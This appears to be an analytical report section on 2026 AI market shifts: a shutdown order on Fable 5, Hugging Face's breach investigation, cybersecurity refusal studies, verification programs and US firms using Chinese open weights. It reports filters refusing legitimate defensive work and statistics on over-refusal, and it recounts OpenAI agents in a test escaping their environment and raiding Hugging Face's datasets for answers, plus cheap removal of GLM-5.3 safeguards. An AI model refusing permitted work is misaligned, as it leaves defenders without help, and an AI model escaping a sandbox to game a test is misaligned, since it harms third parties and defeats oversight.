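Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel dipped in June and recovered in July. Open-weight developers more than doubled their share that month, but most of the gain came out of Google's share. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the order hurt Anthropic's growth in June, but that its overall annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

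Demand for Fable 5 is harder to interpret. Its daily volume on Vercel returned almost exactly to its level before the order, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came, so most potential customers hadn't tried it yet. Vercel doesn't report how many of the original teams came back, so the share of new teams doesn't show how many early users left. Across the businesses Ramp tracks, Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp attributes the low share to the model's price, and analysts and investors told Hammond that politics had become a secondary concern.

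Ramp tracks American businesses, but the order was aimed at foreigners. Vercel and OpenRouter also serve customers abroad, but the published figures don't separate them from American customers. None of these sources would show whether a ministry or bank had downloaded GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, which is the surest protection against another shutdown. Governments also take longer than programmers to change suppliers. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios it was "too early to tell" how such orders would affect the spread of American technology.

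The shutdown was also mild, because few companies had built anything on Fable 5 in three days and Opus 4.8 could replace it. An order that removed an older model, or all of a company's models at once, would probably push many more customers towards open weights. To measure how much the June order reduced trust, researchers would need to compare foreign and American customers of the same provider before and after it. OpenRouter, Vercel and Anthropic could make that comparison from their own records.

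## Refusals and the Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a stricter cybersecurity filter. About two weeks later, while investigating a break-in to its own systems, Hugging Face found that Claude wouldn't analyse much of the evidence. The team switched to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face still had access to Claude, unlike Fable's users in June, but couldn't use it for this kind of work.

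### The break-in and the investigation

The intruder was a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, when the models escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it first reported the break-in on 16 July.

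That first report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The team had to work out what the agents had done and in what order, which credentials they had touched, and which actions were decoys. This would usually take days, but the team used AI agents to do it in hours. It first tried commercial models through their APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained them. The team therefore ran GLM-5.2, then about a month old, on its own machines.

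noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the team used a version that Nvidia had compressed. At about half a byte per weight, it should fit on roughly six 80-gigabyte chips. GLM-5.2 helped to decrypt the intruder's hidden messages, decode its programs and build a tool for studying the log.

Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. On 27 July, its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes its statement that the models "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it.

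The order of events is good evidence that the refusals caused the switch. Hugging Face already had the staff and machines to run an open-weight model, but it tried closed models first and switched only when they failed. Price and novelty, which make the June shutdown hard to interpret, don't explain this switch.

The harm from the refusals is less clear. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, says that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. The log already held nearly all of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face later counted, so most of the analysis probably took place when the attack was over or almost over. The refusals may therefore have slowed the investigation without giving the intruder much more time. Investigations are still urgent after an attack, because a company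 has to know which stolen credentials to replace.

### What one investigation leaves open

Hugging Face's experience can't show how often refusals block legitimate work. In its disclosure, Hugging Face also doesn't mention whether its team had applied for an exemption from Anthropic's filters, which was available for Opus at the time, or how long approval would have taken. It is also an unusual victim because, as Bianco points out, its business is hosting open-weight models, and most organisations couldn't have switched at short notice.

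It is also unclear whether another model would have done as well. The disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with a hosted model from another company or with an American open-weight one such as gpt-oss-120b. This matters because commentators drew conclusions about China from the case. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company unable to use the tool it defended itself with. Such a ban would have ruled out GLM-5.2, but it would have left Hugging Face defenceless only if no other tool could analyse the log. Sherman sensibly asks for working security staff to help design tests of how useful each country's models are for defence.

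David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This argument works well for decoding logs, which anyone with enough chips can now do with GLM-5.2, but poorly for writing new exploits, where GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models.

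The case is evidence that filters can hinder a defender, but not that open-weight models helped an attacker. Many people also took it as proof that attackers use unrestricted models while defenders put up with filters, and on 16 July Hugging Face thought the intruder might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. The intruder was running closed models operated by their own developer, OpenAI, which Bianco says had removed their safeguards for the test.

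Hugging Face also has an interest in the story because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was more restrained in its disclosure, saying the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### Why a filter can't recognise an investigator

Suppose someone asks a model how a piece of malware keeps running after the computer restarts. A defender trying to remove the malware and an attacker trying to copy it may paste in the same code and use the same words. They differ in whether the system's owner has authorised the work, but the text of the request can't establish this because an attacker can claim authorisation too.

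A provider that sees only text therefore has to decide how many honest people to turn away for each attacker it stops. If one in a hundred people who submit a certain exploit is an attacker, blocking everyone who submits it stops 99 defenders for each attacker. That may still be right if the one attacker could do enormous damage. Anthropic chose caution when it brought back Fable 5, saying it had set the filters to "trigger on a set of requests that we know are likely benign", as quoted by The Stack.

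*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that filters judge the technical content of a request and ignore what users say about their intentions. The criteria include how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how complex the work is, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Such a filter might have let Hugging Face decode programs the intruder had already used while still blocking a request for a new exploit. It wouldn't be perfect, because criminals can also learn from decoding one another's malware.

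Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attack data within Hugging Face. Sending the log to a provider would have put credentials for Hugging Face's systems on another company's computers. The company called this a second benefit, so it wasn't the original reason for the switch. An exemption wouldn't have kept the data in-house, and in July Anthropic required customers with an exemption to let it retain their data.

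### How often refusals block honest work

The best measurement of refusals in cybersecurity comes from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that the students sent to AI models, which refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task.

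| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. The difference could have been because students explained themselves more when the task was sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, since people who try to get round safeguards often make them.

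All three models date from 2024, so their exact rates are weak evidence about Fable 5 or GLM-5.2. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals, which they identified by searching for typical phrases. The 291 refusals came from 2,390 conversations, which suggests that each model received only some of the requests. Part of the difference between Claude and Llama may therefore come from which requests each received.

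The zero for log analysis is the most surprising figure, because Hugging Face was trying to analyse a log. The students' logs probably contained little that looked dangerous, while Hugging Face's contained thousands of real attack commands. Filters have also become stricter. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". For a professional who tests exploits, 12% is probably far too low.

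Open-weight models can refuse just as often if someone puts a bad filter on them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested defenses that developers can add to a model, using ordinary safe requests and safe requests that sound dangerous. One defense, Self-Defend, made Google's open-weight Gemma fully refuse more than half of the requests that sounded dangerous. Other combinations of defense and model did much better. Someone who hosts the model has the advantage of being able to choose the filter or do without one.

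There is much less evidence on biology and medicine. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported in June that Fable 5's filter was stopping nearly every session on his account at the first message. In one, he had typed only "hello!", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Claude Code then moved him to Opus 4.8. This looks more like a fault than a judgement about biology, and it doesn't show how often health researchers lose useful answers. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic expected the filters to block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements.

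### Whether refusals change which models people use

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that some security teams turn to open-weight models, which they can run locally, after a hosted service refuses a request. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said researchers need to try exploiting a suspected flaw because it is otherwise almost impossible to confirm that the flaw is dangerous. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the services' filters are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models, particularly the GLM family.

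Some of these people would probably self-host anyway. Crowdfense deals in undisclosed software flaws, and its chief technology officer, Paolo Stagno, said his team searches for flaws and builds exploits on local systems to keep the material in-house. A single unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense has good reason not to send one to Anthropic even if Claude would help. It still uses hosted models for much of its reverse engineering, or figuring out how a finished program works.

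Usage figures don't show customers leaving because of refusals. In July, the first month of Fable 5's stricter filter, Anthropic regained the share of spending on Vercel that it had lost in June. Blocked requests went automatically to Opus 4.8, so many of the people affected stayed with Anthropic. But security is a small part of what customers use these models for, so a large share of security teams could change models without visibly affecting the totals.

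Download counts for model variants with weaker safeguards wouldn't settle the matter either, because they don't show whether people had met a refusal or whether they wanted the model for defence, crime or fiction. Asking a sample of security teams which model they used before and after a refusal, and for which tasks, would be more useful. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that refusals move some security tasks to open-weight models, often Chinese ones. The same companies may go on using Claude for everything else.

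The advice that followed the incident could have a larger effect, because a team that follows it will have an open-weight model installed even if its hosted model never refuses again. Hugging Face told defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it, and within days *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explained how. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback.

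### Exemptions for verified defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI answer that defenders can apply for fewer refusals. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber in July, let approved users look for flaws, analyse malware and check patches, but required further approval to develop exploits. Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program covered its Opus and Sonnet models. People in the industry say that even after approval, the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next, and then a refusal.

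Anthropic has since expanded its scheme twice. In August it gave defenders more access to Mythos 5's cyber skills and set aside $35 million in Claude credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). In October it introduced the current three levels. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
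|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps with the review |

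Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Most users must let Anthropic retain their data, although some organisations can get an exception. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week, to use the program for clients.

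An investigation like Hugging Face's would now come under Defense Access. If Anthropic met its two-day target, a team that applied on the first day of a similar attack would get an answer before the attack ended. But few companies notice an attack on its first day, and people dealing with one have little time to fill out applications. An exemption, like a self-hosted model, is much more useful to a team that has it before an attack begins.

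The program does less for people who only occasionally do security work. In November a product engineer asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed only a one-line fix, and then the filter stopped it. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) objects to waiting days for an exemption, handing over a passport and giving up control of the data to get permission to protect one's own service. Anthropic says that ordinary development doesn't need an exemption and that its general models can review code and patch known issues. The blocked request seems to have been close to that kind of work.

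The exemptions now cover Anthropic's newest models and most routine defensive work, so they have probably helped the security teams that qualify. Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work, which makes it hard to judge how much the exemptions have helped. The company could show this by publishing how many applicants it approves, how long applicants wait and how often its filters still block approved users.

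Even those figures, like the refusal studies, would cover only the legitimate work that the filters hinder. Commey argues that anyone deciding on a release should measure this separately from the misuse that safeguards deter. An attacker whose request Claude refuses can download GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did, which is much worse than Claude at building exploits. The filters are more useful when the gap between the models is wider, and GLM-5.3 narrowed it in August.

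## American companies that build on Chinese weights

Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model for one investigation, but other American companies use such models every day. In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China examined three of them: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three could buy hosted access to the best American models but couldn't get the weights, which mattered much more to Anysphere than to Airbnb.

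### Airbnb

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American providers' servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day and that Airbnb fine-tuned the summarising model. Airbnb told the committees it had never paid a Chinese developer.

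Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that this remark prompted the House inquiry. Chesky had called Qwen very good, fast and cheap, and said that Airbnb's customer service agent used 13 models. After the House committees wrote to him, he stressed in an interview republished by ArcaMax that Airbnb also used American open models. Airbnb now says that American models do the vast majority of its AI work.

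These statements are compatible if Qwen handles a small but visible part of that work. Chesky's first remark probably reflects his motives better, because he made it before Congress was asking. It suggests that Airbnb mainly wanted a cheap, fast model that was good enough. Summarising a support call doesn't require a frontier model, so a small closed one could probably have done it too.

### DoorDash

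DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. The total could be as little as $125,000, so the number of families does not establish heavy use.

DoorDash's engineers have published a detailed comparison of models for reviewing code. In their system, a "scout" model reads a proposed change and flags suspicious parts, and a "reviewer" model checks whether the problems are real. The engineers tried different pairs on 105 past changes. In the table, recall is the share of known problems that a pair found, with serious problems counting for more. The first pair is the one DoorDash was using in production.

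| Scout | Reviewer | Real problems found | Recall | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 504 | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 226 | 32.9% | $5.06 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 396 | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 537 | 65.2% | $3.81 |

With Opus 4.8 as the reviewer, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cut the cost by 40%, but the cheaper pair found 21% fewer problems. Most of the problems it missed were minor. It found 29 of the 40 critical problems, while the production pair found 25, though a difference of four could easily be chance.

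ZenML's *Building a Production AI Code Review Agent with High Engineer Acceptance* reports that DoorDash runs more than 10,000 reviews a week. At that volume, Kimi with Opus would save about $15,600 a week, or roughly $810,000 a year. Kimi with Fable 5 would save about $1,000 a week but find more problems. The real savings are probably smaller, since DoorDash deliberately chose difficult test cases and its average review costs about $3.

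According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab posted that both Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 beat the Anthropic models it used before, at a lower cost. The table supports this for the two models together but not for Kimi alone. DoorDash's published results don't include Fable 5 with a Claude scout, so much of the improvement may have come from Fable. They also don't include a test with an American open-weight scout such as gpt-oss-120b, which would help show whether DoorDash needed a Chinese model. The committees asked the company how its Kimi setup compared with American and other non-Chinese models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*.

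In the best pair of models, Kimi handled the cheaper half of the job and a closed American model handled the rest. With this split, Anthropic would lose some of DoorDash's business, but far from all of it.

### Anysphere

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, sold a model built on Chinese weights under its own name. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Anysphere described Composer 2 as "frontier-level" in its launch post on 19 March 2026 but didn't mention that the model had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Tunguz, an investor, writes that an outside developer worked this out within hours, and that Cursor had more than a million daily users at the time. Willison (2026) quotes a reply in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used the model through an American host, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

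Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company altered Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor first continued the model's training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using a close copy of the software its customers use. During this stage, Fireworks ran the model on computers in the United States and Europe, and Cursor sent Fireworks updated weights after every training step.

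The training raised the model's score on CursorBench, a private test built from Cursor's own engineering work, from 36.0 to 61.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Cursor measured a rise from 65.1 to 73.7, but the improvement is less certain because Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the unaltered model. Composer 2 seems to be much better than the original model at Cursor's kind of work and perhaps only slightly better at standard bug fixing.

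Cursor says it chose Kimi K2.5 after testing coding knowledge and considering how efficiently the model would run. It had few recent American alternatives. Tunguz calculated that leading American open models were eight months old on average, while Chinese ones were seven weeks old.

Of the three companies, Anysphere gives the best evidence that withholding weights sends American developers to Chinese suppliers. It wanted to retrain all of a strong model, which ordinary hosted fine-tuning doesn't allow, and it couldn't do that with Claude or GPT. Price also mattered, because the company wanted to sell Composer 2 for much less than those models, but a lower price for Claude wouldn't have given it a model of its own.

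The next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But in June, Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that Cursor was training a new model from scratch with SpaceXAI, on more than 100,000 chips. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) said this gave it the computing power to build stronger models. Anysphere had therefore found a way to stop relying on Moonshot within about five months, but very few companies could do the same.

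### What closed providers can offer instead

Closed providers could meet many of these companies' needs without publishing any weights.

| What the customer wants | Company | What a closed provider could offer |
|---|---|---|
| A low price | All three | A smaller or cheaper model |
| A model adapted to a routine task | Airbnb | Hosted fine-tuning |
| A model retrained for a new product | Anysphere | Customised training, if the provider will help a competitor |
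| Control over data | Airbnb | Hosting in an American cloud or on the customer's premises |
| Better results for the same money | DoorDash, Anysphere | A better model |

Price is the simplest thing for closed developers to compete on. In November 2025, Chinese models typically cost about a fifth as much as foreign ones, according to figures in The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Closed developers can narrow that gap by cutting prices or selling a small model for routine work.

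Control over data explains why Airbnb avoids Alibaba's own API, but it doesn't explain very well why the company prefers Qwen to a closed American model. Running Qwen on American servers keeps customers' data away from Alibaba, but so would using Claude through an American cloud company. Even an organisation that can't send data to any outside server can use a closed model, because Google has sold Gemini for use in customers' own data centres since 2025, including on machines with no internet connection. The customer controls the data but doesn't get weights it can freely alter or move elsewhere.

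In December 2025, Amazon launched Nova Forge for customers who want to make deeper changes to a model. A customer takes a partly trained version of one of Amazon's Nova models and continues training it on a mix of its own data and Amazon's. This is the closest a closed provider has come to what Anysphere did with Kimi, but the customer has to start from Nova and run the finished model on Amazon's cloud, even if another host is cheaper.

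Providers can also withdraw such offers, as OpenAI will when it ends self-serve fine-tuning for its remaining customers in January 2027. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can do so again at any time.

There is little evidence on whether hosted fine-tuning services keep customers away from open weights. OpenAI is closing one, which suggests that the service wasn't vital to keeping large customers, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. If many of its fine-tuning customers move to Qwen or Kimi in January, while similar customers who never fine-tuned stay, hosted fine-tuning had probably been keeping the customers who left.

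### Hosted closed models and self-hosted open ones: a cost comparison

Self-hosting an open-weight model saves money only at a high enough volume, and that volume depends on the price of the closed alternative. Suppose a company summarises 250,000 support cases a day, as Airbnb does, and each takes 3,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. The standard version of Composer 2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor doesn't publish its weights, so this is a real price for a cheap closed model, although Cursor built it for programming. At that price, each summary would cost:

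(3,000 × $0.50 + 200 × $2.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.002

A premium model at ten times the price would cost $0.02 per summary.

Suppose a company hosts a medium-sized open-weight model itself, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $25,000 each, spread over three years, the chips cost $183 a day. Assume that other hardware, electricity and space cost another $183 a day, and that one engineer costs $250,000 a year, or $685 a day. The total is about $1,050 a day, as long as eight chips can handle the work.

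| Summaries per day | Cheap closed model | Premium closed model | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $50 | $500 | $1,050 |
| 250,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $1,050 |

On these assumptions, a company with Airbnb's volume would save almost $4,000 a day by replacing a premium model and lose $550 a day by replacing a cheap one. It would break even at about 52,500 summaries a day if it replaced the premium model and 525,000 if it replaced the cheap one. A company that already employs the engineer for other work would break even at a much lower volume. Many companies avoid the fixed cost by paying an American host to run the open-weight model, which spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers.

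Self-hosting is much harder with the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Its compressed weights could just fit on 35, but a working service also needs memory for the requests it is processing. At the H100 price, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million, or about $1,460 a day over three years, excluding networking and staff.

Airbnb could afford to host K3 itself, but a small software company or a hospital would struggle to justify the cost. For them, K3 is a hosted model, much like Claude. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach found that K3 handled files and edits well enough that he forgot where his requests were going. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* points out that whoever has the weights sets the usage policy, so K3's users can avoid many of Fable 5's refusals. Those who rent K3 are subject to the host's policy, but they can switch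 hosts.

### Dependence and security

In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two committee chairmen accept that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models, including capability, cost, customisation and a wish not to rely on a few closed providers. But they worry about the later consequences, and compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

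The chairmen think Chinese models could be worse than radio tower equipment, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, where a physical inspection won't reveal it. They also warn that licence terms are changing. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The comparison with Huawei works poorly for a model that a company has already downloaded, because the copy keeps working whatever Alibaba or Moonshot decides. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June. Replacing a Chinese model also looks more like changing suppliers than rebuilding a telephone network. DoorDash told the committees that one such model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

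Dependence on future models is a more serious concern. Cursor's customers expect it to keep up with Claude and GPT, so it needs a better base model every few months. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a company like Cursor could keep using an old model but would gradually fall behind, while Airbnb's summaries wouldn't get worse.

Much of the committees' security evidence concerns attackers rather than companies like Airbnb. Their report describes an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It also cites an experiment in which removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This evidence gives good reason to worry about publishing such weights, but it does little to justify stopping DoorDash from reviewing code with Kimi, since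 that wouldn't prevent anyone else from downloading GLM-5.3.

There is less evidence of risk to users themselves. The committees concede that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the chance of sending data to China. But they cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Enterprise DNA's *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business* reports that the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton has documented similar risks in code. Insecure code matters more for Cursor, whose customers use the code its model writes, than for a company that uses a model to summarise telephone calls. Researchers could test whether Cursor's retraining removed this behaviour from Kimi by giving the same prompts to Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.

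### Proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal work

The House report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for exceptions. Contractors don't yet have to follow these proposals.

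An earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models without special approval, according to MeriTalk. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported progress on a milder bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A CNBC report quoted by Slashdot says the administration could also consider procurement bans that cover private companies serving the government.

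A ban covering federal contract work could affect a contractor's other projects too. If its programmers use the same tool for every customer, the company would have to drop it or maintain a separate one for federal work. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money, which is an argument for a rule. Airbnb's use of American servers suggests that his claim is too sweeping.

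Contractors would also have to know which models they are using. Cursor didn't disclose in its launch post that Composer 2 contained Kimi. DoorDash tested Composer 2.5 as a scout too, so Kimi K2.5 reached its engineers through an American supplier. In November 2025, The Wire China reported speculation that SWE-1.5, a programming model from the American start-up Cognition, came from Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Cognition didn't respond to questions. The committees therefore want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product. A ban would be very hard to enforce without this list, which would help buyers even if there were no ban.

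The government can't withdraw copies people already have, so a ban would mostly change what law-abiding contractors use, and it would affect them unequally. A contractor that uses Qwen for cheap summaries could switch to a small closed American model at little cost. One that retrains a model, as Anysphere did, would need American weights. The committees note that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If the ban came before better American models, that contractor would have to build on a weaker model or give up the product.

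## American labs that release open weights themselves

A contractor that had to give up Chinese weights could turn to American ones, which OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon all publish. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models that are much better than the ones they give away. They might release open models to influence people who would otherwise get weights from Alibaba or Moonshot. Signs of that influence would be people using the models and building on them, rivals cutting their prices, and other developers copying the models' licences, file formats or safety tests.

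### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* describes as its first open-weight models since GPT-2. According to United Nations University's *OpenAI's gpt-oss*, the larger model has 117 billion weights and the smaller one 21 billion. For each token, the larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its weights and the smaller one 3.6 billion, which makes them quick and cheap to run. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about half a byte each, so the larger model is roughly 60 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller one fits on a good laptop.

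OpenAI released its open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Alibaba had already released many Qwen models under the same licence, so OpenAI was following the custom of open developers. Chinese competition probably encouraged the release. Shortly after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history on releasing open weights.

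OpenAI kept its better models for paying customers. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b was nine points below GPT-5, which came out the same month.

OpenAI trained both models to refuse dangerous requests and filtered some hazardous material out of the training data. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider such filtering one of the most durable protections for open weights, because nobody can reactivate a skill that a model never learned. They have less confidence in refusal training, which a little more training can often undo. The refusals in gpt-oss therefore mostly affect people who use the models as published, including those with honest requests.

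Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how much harm a skilled user could do with the weights. The fine-tuned model still scored below OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

That last comparison depends on what other developers have published, so strong Chinese releases made it easier for OpenAI to conclude that its own release would add little risk. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it was testing a product it hoped to release. Someone with better methods might later get more capability out of the same weights.

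### Many downloads, fewer derivatives

gpt-oss has had many downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. The table shows the two most downloaded models in each size class on 23 May 2026.

| Weights | Most downloaded | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 43 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B, 207 million | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 175 million |
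| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, 152 million | Qwen2.5-7B, 134 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b, 68 million | Qwen2.5-14B, 38 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B, 22 million | Qwen3-Next-80B, 15 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b, 38 million | Mixtral 8x22B, 6 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 25 million | Llama 3.1 405B, 21 million |

American models led four of the seven classes, which is more than one would expect from their benchmark scores. But Alibaba offers many more models, and its small ones are very popular. People downloaded its Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026, compared with 32.8 million downloads for OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

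Small models collect downloads easily because they are cheap to run and programmers load them in automated tests. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of its own size and age:

relative adoption = downloads after t days / tenth-highest downloads after t days in the same size class

By this measure gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month but fell to 7 after three, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. Part of OpenAI's success came from choosing a size with few strong rivals, since Moonshot and Z.ai mostly build much larger models. That choice was sensible because far more organisations can afford one chip than 35.

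Fewer people have built on gpt-oss-20b than on Qwen3-8B, even though it had slightly more downloads by May (68 million against 63 million). AI World, in an analysis funded by Nvidia, counts over 1,700 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and says only that gpt-oss-20b has passed 500. Qwen3-8B came out a few months earlier, and it is smaller, so it is cheaper to fine-tune. OpenAI also released only finished chat models, without the base versions that many people prefer to start from.

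In January 2026, five months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Chinese developers accounted for 72.7% of OpenRouter traffic to that month's ten most-used open models, according to Lambert and Brand. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* concluded around the same time that nobody was likely to displace Qwen overall during 2026, but that gpt-oss had shown American developers where they could compete.

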